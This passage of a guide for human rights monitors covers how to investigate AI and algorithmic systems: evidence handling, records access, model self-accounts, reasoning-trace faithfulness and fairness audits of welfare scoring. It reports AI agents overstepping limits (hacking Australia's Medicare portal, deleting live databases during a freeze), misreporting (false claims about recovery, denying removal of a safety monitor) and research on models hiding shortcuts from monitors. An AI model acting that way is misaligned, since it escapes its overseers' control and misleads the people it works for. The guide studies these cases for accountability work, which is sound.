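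The monitor then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that a program derives from a file's contents. A toy version might add up the letters' positions in the alphabet. The word "stop" gives 70 and "skip" gives 55, so replacing one with the other would change the hash. But "post" also gives 70, so the toy version would miss a change from "stop" to "post". SHA-256, a widely used real method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. If the monitor emails the hash to a lawyer on the day she collects the page, she can later show that her copy has not changed since, but not that the page was authentic when she collected it.

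To preserve an item, the monitor keeps one untouched evidentiary copy and works only on other copies. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley repeat the usual advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. The monitor also starts a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the item, when, and what they did with it. *Chain of Custody*, the international law group PILPG's guide for human rights documenters, notes that courts may admit evidence without a perfect chain, but that judges give more weight to evidence with a strong one. The monitor's chain begins only when she collects the page. In the brother's case, the sister may have kept the 212 pages on her laptop for weeks before handing them over, so the monitor should ask who else used the laptop and whether the original file is still there.

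Verification covers the source, the file and the content. The woman's earlier posts may show whether she has epilepsy, or whether she has a long-running dispute with the company. The page's source code may confirm where the page came from. In the conversation, a phrase such as "as you told me last week" would suggest that the chatbot was using memory that the link does not include. During analysis, the monitor would then identify the missing settings as the main gap and begin the cycle again by writing to the woman to ask for an export.

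The Protocol appeared two years before ChatGPT and covers material that anyone can find online, so it would not apply directly to the brother's private account. Its chapter on the investigation process does not explain how to record a model's version, system prompt, custom instructions or memory, or how to find out whether a user regenerated a reply until she got the one she wanted. Some of its checks, such as working out when a photograph was taken from the length of the shadows, are of no use for a chat. It also calls for identifying who wrote an item, but a chat has a human author and a machine one, and the human's messages influence the machine's. An organisation could fill most of these gaps by adding fields to its collection form for the product, the model name on the screen, the account type, the custom instructions, the memory settings and the number of attempts.

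### Routes to records that others hold

Freedom of information laws let people request documents from public bodies. A monitor could use them to ask the welfare office for its contract with the software firm, the cut-off score, the date of each software update, and the monthly number of claims and refusals in each district. District totals would help her find out whether the software refuses a larger share of claims from one district. They also reveal little about individuals, so the office would have less reason to withhold them. The office may still refuse, citing trade secrets or fraud prevention, or answer that the firm holds the logs. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* notes that many published investigations into government systems, such as those in Rotterdam, France and Denmark, took years of persistent research.

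These laws generally do not cover private companies, but they can be used to obtain what a company sends to a government. Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), released emails in which an OpenAI employee discussed press plans for an announcement and invited a minister to comment. Such emails can show what a company told officials, but not how its system behaved.

People can also demand a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the similar British law. The organisation usually has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. A refused claimant could write to the welfare office, and the brother could write to OpenAI, which accepts requests even from people who cannot sign in. For some fully automated decisions, the person is also entitled to meaningful information about the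 logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. A monitor could help dozens of claimants send the same request and compare the answers, although those who agree to take part may not be typical of the 340.

Courts can order companies to keep and hand over much more. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. But someone has to bring a lawsuit first, and a court may forbid the parties to publish what they receive. A lawyer can write to the company early and ask it to preserve the records, because some are soon deleted. OpenAI,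 for example, says it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include many that decide who gets public benefits, to be able to log events automatically. Both the provider (the Act's term for the developer) and the deployer will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) moved most of the high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Some of the rules will not apply until 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Even after the duties apply, an office may have lawfully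 deleted the log if a claimant contacts a monitor seven months after a refusal.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident. The amendment does not seem to have postponed this duty, which is in a different chapter. But the EU did delay some of the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Since August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Neither duty gives the public a right to read the reports. A monitor's best use of the Act may be to persuade a regulator or equality body to ask for the records, since those bodies have powers she lacks.

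Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets regulators require very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers internal data for studying systemic risks in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A small human rights group would probably need a university as a partner. Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated, which generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It could cover a chatbot built into a designated social network but not a similar one on its own website. It is also designed for studying risks across a service, so it would be a poor way to get one person's transcript.

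### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The government might never have learned of the breach if the company had not found and reported it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

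OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a vulnerability. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

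An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the company had not notified the government earlier because it did not know about the breach (*OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). That explains the delay from June to August, but not the 29 days between August 12 and September 10. OpenAI was already reviewing how it reports such attacks before it sent the email. MLex reported on September 5 that the company would share a reporting framework in the coming weeks (*OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026).

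Services Australia could itself establish that a break-in was possible, and the portal's logs might also show which requests reached it. But only OpenAI had the agent's transcript, which would show the agent's instructions, what else it tried and what it did with the data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government had found no evidence of access to personal information so far. The strength of both findings depends on how complete the logs were and how carefully people searched them, which outsiders cannot check.

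OpenAI's accounts also differed in detail. In its statement to Forlini, the company said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In its email to Services Australia, it added that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. Albanese had also mentioned that the agent wrote files, but a monitor who relied on the company's press statement would have missed this.

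The email and the timeline are public largely because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it on November 23. These pages are good evidence of who knew what and when, but they document the response to the breach much better than the breach itself. Even with the agent's logs, an outside group would struggle to repeat OpenAI's review. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) reports that the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing data about its agents' attacks. However, a group could realistically ask for the transcript of this one run and have a specialist compare it with the portal's logs.

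### Consent and the privacy of transcripts

People tell chatbots things they would not tell an interviewer, so an export of the brother's account could include years of conversations about his health, money and relationships. It could also name a doctor and a former girlfriend who never agreed to be included. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley advise investigators to include identifiable personal information in their analysis only with the person's consent and for a direct investigative purpose.

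While the brother is too ill to give that consent, the monitor could encrypt the file, record its hash and stop reading, unless someone with legal authority to act for him agrees to more. This keeps the evidence safe without using it. If he refuses when he recovers, the monitor should delete the file, even if it would have made a strong case.

The monitor can only be sure that nothing important is missing if she reads everything, but doing so would intrude on privacy. One compromise is for the brother's lawyer to keep the full export and give the monitor its hash along with the relevant conversations. If the company later accuses her of selective quotation, an independent expert can confirm that the lawyer's copy still matches the hash and check what she left out.

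A share link is a poor way to hand over such material, because anyone with a link from a personal account can open it and the user cannot restrict it to named people. In 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results because their owners had ticked an option to make them discoverable. OpenAI then withdrew the option. Removing names from a published excerpt may not protect the person if the original is still online, because a reader can search for an exact quotation. Monitors who use AI tools to sort transcripts also need to know what happens to the text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before reviewing posts and used only language models that do not keep inputs for training.

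### Legal risks for researchers

Many platforms' terms prohibit automated collection, and OpenAI's forbid users to extract its chatbot's output automatically. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks such a rule, which may also cut off access to the evidence. Threats alone can stop research. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, ended a study of Instagram after Facebook told it that the project broke the platform's terms, although volunteers had donated the data through the group's software, which they had installed in their own browsers.

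Some companies sue over data collected from their platforms. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over reports that used such data. A US judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that X was punishing the group for its speech. X appealed, and even a successful defence might cost more than a small organisation can afford. In the United States, people who collect public pages face a more serious risk from breach-of-contract claims than from hacking charges. When LinkedIn was in a dispute with hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, an appeals court found that hiQ had probably not broken the federal hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

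The EU's Digital Services Act requires designated platforms to let eligible researchers use publicly accessible data, and the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 partly for obstructing this. The Act's researcher access rules do not protect someone who enters a private account. If a user's sister signs in with his password to download his chats, she may break the company's terms and, in some countries, a computer misuse law. A monitor who asked her to do it could be liable too. It is safer to wait until the brother gives written permission or someone with legal authority requests the chats through the company's privacy portal.

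## Whether a model's account of itself is testimony

An investigator can often ask an AI system why it did something, and it will usually reply in fluent first-person sentences. The reply looks like testimony, but a language model only partly meets the conditions for a witness, who must have perceived the event, be able to answer questions about it, and be able to face consequences for lying.

A model receives some record of events. An agent that runs a command gets the result back as text, but it gets only what the surrounding software passes on. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages. A model also has no guaranteed view of the calculations that produced its words. People aren't very good at identifying the causes of their own behavior either. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers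 who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right most often, though none of them gave its position as the reason. Human witnesses are therefore more useful on what they saw than on why they or anyone else acted.

Repeated questioning may be a weaker test of a model's account than of a person's. It can expose a human liar because he has to keep his story consistent while remembering what happened, and his memory doesn't change with the question. A model may have no record of the event except the conversation, and each question becomes part of the text it responds to. The company may also have replaced the version involved in the event.

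A model doesn't meet the last condition at all. A witness who lies in court risks prosecution, and one who lies to a monitor risks his reputation, but a model faces no comparable consequence. The company may be liable for what its chatbot tells people, but that doesn't mean it vouches for the chatbot's explanation of an incident.

A monitor should treat a model's statement as an output of the system she is investigating. Sometimes the statement is itself the harm, as when a chatbot falsely tells a patient that it has emailed his doctor. Its value as evidence of anything else depends on when the model generated it and what information the model based it on.

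### Reasoning traces, later explanations and fresh sessions

Suppose the welfare office starts using an agent to manage claims. At 10:14 the agent closes a claim as withdrawn, though the claimant never withdrew it. The log contains a reasoning trace from just before: "No reply to our letter. Marking it withdrawn clears the backlog." At 10:30, in the same session, a clerk asks the agent why it closed the claim, and it replies that it misread a date. A week later, a monitor asks the same model in a new session, and it answers that the claimant probably missed a deadline.

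The model wrote the trace before it acted, so the trace could have influenced the action, unlike the 10:30 explanation. The model generated that explanation from the session history, including the clerk's annoyed question, and possibly without the trace, because some products remove earlier reasoning before the next message. In the new session, the model had no record of the claim unless the product has a memory feature. Its reply was a guess based on the monitor's question and whatever it had learned in training about benefits offices.

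The three accounts also contradict each other. The monitor shouldn't ask the model to settle which is correct, because its answer would only be a fourth account.

### Questioning a model that tends to agree

Models are prone to sycophancy, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) defines as aligning a response with a user's stated or inferred beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong. This tendency weakens most of the techniques that Human Rights Watch and others use to test a witness.

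A model can supply times, file names and error codes for an event that never happened, and unlike a person inventing a story, it doesn't tend to run out of details. A detail therefore counts as evidence only if the monitor can check it against another record.

Repeating a question is also less informative. Within one session, the model's first answer is part of the text it works from, so a consistent second answer may largely copy the first. If the answer changes, the repeated question may have caused the change. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* reviews studies in which users challenged a model's first answer. The models frequently accepted false suggestions and built further errors on them in later turns. Repeating the question in fresh sessions shows how much the answers vary, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

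Separate interviews don't help if every session is with the same model. Asking a different model whether the first model's explanation is right may not help either, because the second model may agree only because the explanation is persuasive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to exercises in three ways. Two of them reduced average performance by 11% and 7%, but performance fell by 34% when the wrong suggestion came with a justification written by another model. Some of the strongest models in the test were among the most vulnerable.

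Open questions are the technique most worth keeping. "What happened to the database?" gives a model less to agree with than "Why did you delete the database?" The tone of the question can matter too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. When users stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed emotion. When a distressed sister demands that a companion chatbot admit what it did to her brother, her question is both leading and emotional, which is about the worst way to ask, though she is not at fault.

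Even when a model disagrees, it may not do so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested replies to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that models often mixed their corrections with hedging and agreeable phrases. A reply that opens with "You're right to be worried" may go on to dispute the accusation, and a monitor who quotes only the opening would misreport a denial as an admission. The monitor should keep the whole exchange, including every question before the quoted answer.

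### Agents that confess

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. When he questioned it, the agent described "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty.

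The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a Replit spokesperson later said that saved checkpoints had made this possible. The agent was right about the deletion but wrong about the remedy, and Lemkin could only find this out by checking the database. The best public evidence for the deletion is the missing data and a post by Replit's chief executive acknowledging it. The only public support for the claim that the agent panicked is the agent's own statement.

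Lemkin had also pressed the agent hard. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin asked it to write an apology letter to Replit's support staff. Because Lemkin asked for the apology, it is weak evidence that the agent had done something wrong.

A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, a company that manages data for car rental firms. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, its cloud provider. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* prints the statement the agent produced afterwards. It contains several different sorts of claim:

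| Claim in the agent's statement | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them | The system prompt and settings |
| The user never asked it to delete anything | The transcript |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | The log of pages and files it opened |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy | Possibly a reasoning trace from before the deletion |

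The record is better evidence than the model's statement for the first three. The statement adds to the record only on the fourth, where it is also least reliable because the model wrote it after seeing the result.

Police and courts face a related problem because people sometimes confess to crimes they did not commit. A good test of a confession is whether it includes a detail that only the culprit would know. This test rarely works on a model, because any detail from the session's history is already in the log, and the model may have made up any other detail.

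A model's confession may be only weak evidence that it did what it is accused of. Suppose an agent that deleted a file confesses 90% of the time when a user accuses it, and one that didn't confesses 60% of the time. A confession then multiplies the odds that the agent deleted the file by 1.5, so an investigator who thought this was 50% likely would raise that to only 60%. These rates are invented, but a monitor could get real ones by accusing the same model of things that its log shows it did not do.

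Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* argues that a language model cannot confess or apologise, and only produces plausible responses. That is a fair objection to headlines about chatbots apologising, but a plausible response may still summarise the session accurately. If a company refuses to release a log, a user could ask the agent to list the commands it ran, then use the list to request specific records.

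Confessions can also distract from the people responsible. The PocketOS statement, as Gizmodo prints it, blames the agent for nearly everything. It doesn't explain why the agent had access that let it delete a live database, or why one request could also destroy the backups. People at one or more companies made those decisions, and all of them benefit if the public concludes that the AI did it and is sorry. Gizmodo's writer asks how anyone could expect the chatbot to apportion fault accurately, and says such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own.

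### Whether reasoning traces reflect what drives the output

A model's reasoning trace comes before the action, so it has a stronger claim to be evidence of motive than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what actually led to the output, and they often test this by planting a hint. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful trace should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When the hint presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

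Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of hint, so a monitor cannot use a single figure to decide how far to trust a particular trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked through 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the hints that the researchers classed as harmful but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

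Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did the reverse by writing a false thought into the reasoning trace and letting the model continue as though it had produced it. Three open models included Albert Einstein more than 99% of the time when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers then inserted a line saying that the model must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans, or a milder line saying that his name had become political propaganda. They did the same for 50 questions, 100 times per model, and asked each model why it had left the item out.

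| Model | Kept the expected item after the extreme thought | Disclosed the extreme thought when asked | Disclosed the milder thought when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text usually changed the answer, so these traces did affect what the models produced. But when the models explained their answers afterwards, they mostly left out the real cause, which was in the trace, and gave another, for example that the list favoured a diversity of fields. The researchers seem to have asked the question even when Einstein was still on the list, which would make DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates look lower than they should. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on explanations given later in a session.

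Training can also make traces less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the frequency of words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

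If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number not mentioned in the traces would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone counting shortcuts from the traces would have reported a slight improvement. This was a small run and not part of any production model, but Ezell and colleagues cite earlier research in which penalising a model's reasoning about cheating also led it to hide the behaviour. A monitor who obtains traces should ask the developer whether any training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in them. She should also check whether she has the original text, because commercial chatbots often show users only a summary.

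### The case for reading traces anyway

Many researchers would object that these experiments understate how useful traces are. A model can easily use a planted hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but an agent with a complicated plan, such as finding a password, copying a file and avoiding an alarm, will probably need to work some of it out in text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, though it also cites work showing that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

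Investigators have learned a lot from traces. One exposed the plan to skip the checks on OpenAI's coding agent, and METR, an independent evaluator, used traces to study why OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. A monitor would be foolish to ignore traces just because they are sometimes misleading.

An incriminating trace is much stronger evidence than an innocent one, which does little to clear the system. Suppose a model mentions a hint 25% of the time when the hint influenced it and 1% of the time when it didn't. Starting from even odds, a mention raises the probability of influence to 96%, but no mention lowers it only to 43%. The 1% is an assumption, and it would be too low for a model that often considers plans it then rejects. Still, if a trace sets out a plan and a log then shows the agent carrying it out, that is good evidence that the plan played a part.

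### A rule for monitors

A monitor can quote a model's statement as evidence that the model produced it, and can use it as a lead. She should not publish a claim about what the system did, or why, based only on that statement. A trace from before the action can support a finding about the reason if she has authenticated it and the logged actions match it. If the actions don't match the trace, she should describe them without concluding why the system took them.

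A case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 is a good test of whether a model's account of itself is testimony. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 6 an agent running on the GPT-6 Astra model was reusing code from a different project and removed the monitor that was watching it. The agent then denied this to the programmer. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial, but both outlets relied on OpenAI's account, so they count as one source.

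Suppose an observer obtained the log and could authenticate it. Under the rule, she could publish that the agent removed the monitor, because the code change shows it, and that it then gave the programmer a false answer, because the transcript shows that. She could not yet write that it lied. The agent might have dropped the monitor as a side effect of copying the code and answered without checking, or it might have meant to conceal what it did. A trace from just before the denial or a replay of the task with details changed might help to settle this. *Why do models task game*, a study of models that meet the letter of a task without really doing it, used replays of this kind and found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended partly on what the model believed about oversight. That is better evidence of motive than the model's own explanation. OpenAI, with far more access than any outsider,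 said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for its agents' behaviour.

The denial is still a reason to check the log again. Another agent might have used the same account, or a programmer's change might have been logged as the agent's. If the log proves accurate, the monitor should report the denial alongside it and send her questions to OpenAI, because the right of reply belongs to the company and the agent cannot exercise it on the company's behalf.

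## Testing a system to support an allegation

Suppose a monitor asks the brother's chatbot 100 questions about stopping medication, and 12 of the replies tell the user to stop without seeing a doctor. She now has evidence of the chatbot's disposition, which is how it tends to behave under given conditions, but not of what it told the brother. Only a record of his conversation can show that, though the record can't show whether such advice is rare or many other users receive it too.

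The test makes the complaint more plausible, as a transcript from another user who got the same advice would. It also gives a rough idea of whether other people are at risk. Unlike with a past event, the monitor can change one detail at a time, such as whether the user mentions a diagnosis, to find out what prompts the advice.

But her 100 questions did not lead anyone to stop taking tablets, so test results alone do not document a harm. The company can also answer that real users don't write such questions. Harmless replies don't refute the complaint either. If the chatbot gives the advice in one in 50 conversations like the brother's, there is about a two in three chance that 20 test conversations will all be harmless (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

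### What "unfair" means for software that flags people

For software that scores or sorts people, such as the welfare office's, the allegation is usually that it treats one group worse than another. Amnesty International's toolkit for investigating algorithms gives three ways to check this:

- Demographic parity means that the software flags the same share of each group.
- Predictive parity means that the same share of flags is correct in each group.
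- Equal false positive rates mean that, among people who did nothing wrong, the software flags the same share of each group.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose the office's software checks for overpayments in two districts with 1,000 claimants each. There are errors in 200 claims in the north and 100 in the south. In both districts the software finds 80% of the errors, and half of the claims it flags contain an error.

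| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Errors the software finds | 160 | 80 |
| Correct claims it wrongly flags | 160 | 80 |
| Share of all claimants flagged | 32% | 16% |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Share of correct claims wrongly flagged | 160 of 800, or 20% | 80 of 900, or 8.9% |

The software satisfies predictive parity, so the office can truthfully say that a flagged claimant is equally likely to have made an error in either district. But a claimant who made no error is more than twice as likely to be investigated in the north as in the south.

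The gap follows from the different error rates. If *p* is the share of claims with an error, *s* the share of errors the software finds, and *v* the share of flags that are right, then the false positive rate is *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*. For the north this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, or 20%, and for the south 0.111 × 1 × 0.8, or 8.9%. If the software makes some mistakes and *p* differs between the districts, the office cannot have the same *s*, *v* and false positive rate in both. To bring the north down to 8.9%, it would have to flag only 71 correct claims there. Then 160 of 231 flags (69%) would be right, and a flag in the north would be stronger evidence of an error than a flag in the south.

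In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the finding and objected to the measure, pointing out that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both sides' calculations were roughly correct. The recorded reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants, and the dispute led researchers, including the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, to prove that an imperfect system cannot satisfy both measures when the groups' rates differ.

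The false positive rate fits most human rights complaints best, because the complainant usually says she did nothing wrong. It is also the hardest rate to calculate, since the monitor has to know who really did nothing wrong, and official records may be misleading on this. If the office has always checked the north more closely, it will have found more errors there, and the 200 and 100 may partly reflect its past suspicion of the north.

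Amnesty's toolkit also warns that a system may discriminate even when it meets a definition of fairness. Software can apply the same rule to everyone but use records that are more often out of date for poor people, as happened with Serbia's Social Card registry. Monitors should choose a measure before seeing the results, or publish the results of every measure they calculate, because a company statistician will notice if they report only the most alarming one.

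### Rotterdam: code, model and data

The number of these measures an investigator can calculate depends on her access to the system. She can do white-box testing if she has code, data or documentation, but only black-box testing if she has just the system's outputs or outcomes. Amnesty's toolkit describes three levels of access and illustrates each with an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom.

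The fullest access was in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine learning model to score each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how Lighthouse spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the list of inputs and finally the trained model. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it, and the file behind the charts turned out to contain real records without names. Lighthouse took legal advice and kept the records for its analysis, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law. A human rights group would need its own legal advice before doing the same.

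The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who had been investigated, and used the interviews to help decide which combinations of inputs to test.

They tested each input in two ways. For gender, they first compared the scores of the men and women in the data. This shows whether the groups' scores differ but not why, because the women might also be younger or poorer. They then made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, left all other inputs unchanged, and scored both copies. Any difference in scores between the copies must come from the gender input.

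In the real data, women scored 0.01 higher than men on average. When only gender changed, the gap was almost 0.02, so other differences between the men and women had masked part of the effect. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole, but when only parenthood changed, the factor for people with one child was 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to have. Recording everyone as having poor rather than good Dutch made them 2.22 times as likely to be flagged. When the reporters changed many inputs at once, giving everyone the profile of a migrant mother made a flag more than five times as likely as giving everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

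The paired copies are about as strong as causal evidence gets in this field, because they show that the model itself responds to gender or language. They don't show that the flags were wrong. The city withheld the labels recording who had broken the rules, so Braun and colleagues could test demographic parity but not predictive parity or false positive rates. According to a newer version of the methodology by Lighthouse Reports, those labels covered unintentional breaches as well as deliberate ones, so they would have needed care anyway.

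The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had some breach on record, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. That is little data on young people for a model whose most important input was age, and the exact ratios might be different for Rotterdam's real population.

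Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had suspended the model because its own tests had found similar bias. The code included a script for checking whether particular groups were over-represented, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. The city had retrained the model every year, so the results apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

### France: code only

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores more than 13 million households on the risk that it has overpaid them. The newspaper Le Monde obtained the source code of three versions of the scoring model through a freedom of information request. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* focuses on the version used from 2014 to 2020, because the agency had hidden most of the variable names in the newer one.

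The older version had 33 variables. The code adds or subtracts points for each one, then converts the total *t* into a risk score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and another 0.41 points brings it to 0.6, roughly the level at which the agency starts an investigation. A single answer could be worth up to 0.89 points. Some of the rules look arbitrary. A claimant's score went up if she had last emailed the agency three or four months earlier, and came down again after five. That rule alone could move someone with a score of 0.52 over the threshold.

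Lighthouse Reports had no data on real households, so it constructed profiles. For each profile, the reporters fixed its defining traits, found the lowest and highest totals that the remaining variables could produce, and averaged the scores across that range. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66, which is above the threshold. These averages are rough because the method treats every total in the range as equally likely, when real people presumably cluster in some parts of it. Lighthouse acknowledges a related problem with traits that occur together. Having a teenage child raised the score and being over 34 lowered it, but parents of teenagers are usually over 34. The code is good evidence that disability benefits raised a score, but it can't show how many disabled workers the agency investigated.

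CNAF also released totals for more than 700,000 investigations triggered by the model since 2019. In 35% of them the household had to repay money, compared with about 15% in random checks from 2016 and 2017. The model was therefore better than chance at finding overpayments, although in 17% of the investigations the agency owed the household money. The agency gave no breakdown by group, so Lighthouse could not calculate predictive parity or false positive rates. CNAF said it used the variables without discriminatory intent, and its director confirmed that it had never audited any of its models for bias.

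In October 2024, Amnesty International and 14 other organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system, according to Amnesty's *France* (2024). Ten more had joined the case by January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement issued through the European anti-racism network ENAR.

That same month the agency brought in a new model. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the model's designers left out gender, nationality, address and claimants' contacts with the agency, and that no variable for disability benefits remained in the final version. A household investigated today therefore can't rely on Lighthouse's test of the old code, but it can look up which factors count against it, because the agency now publishes the weights. In the formula for older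 payments, for example, receiving more than €250 a month in wage top-ups multiplies the odds of a large, lasting overpayment by 2.7. Caf concludes that the remaining effects on different groups are objectively justified, which is a legal judgement that a court might not share. The agency also plans to measure how often it checks each group, and a monitor could ask for those figures.

### Sweden: outcomes only

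Sweden's social insurance agency refused to explain how its fraud model worked, but Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data on the results of the agency's investigations. According to Amnesty International USA, they could do so only because a government inspectorate had already requested the same data.

The dataset covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017, with their demographic characteristics. The team applied six standard measures of fairness, including the three above. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the model selected too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. People in these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely to be flagged.

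This result is in one respect stronger than those from Rotterdam and France, although the reporters had less access. It concerns real people who had done nothing wrong, and neither Rotterdam's model nor France's code could identify such people. It can't show which input caused the difference, or whether anyone at the agency knew about it.

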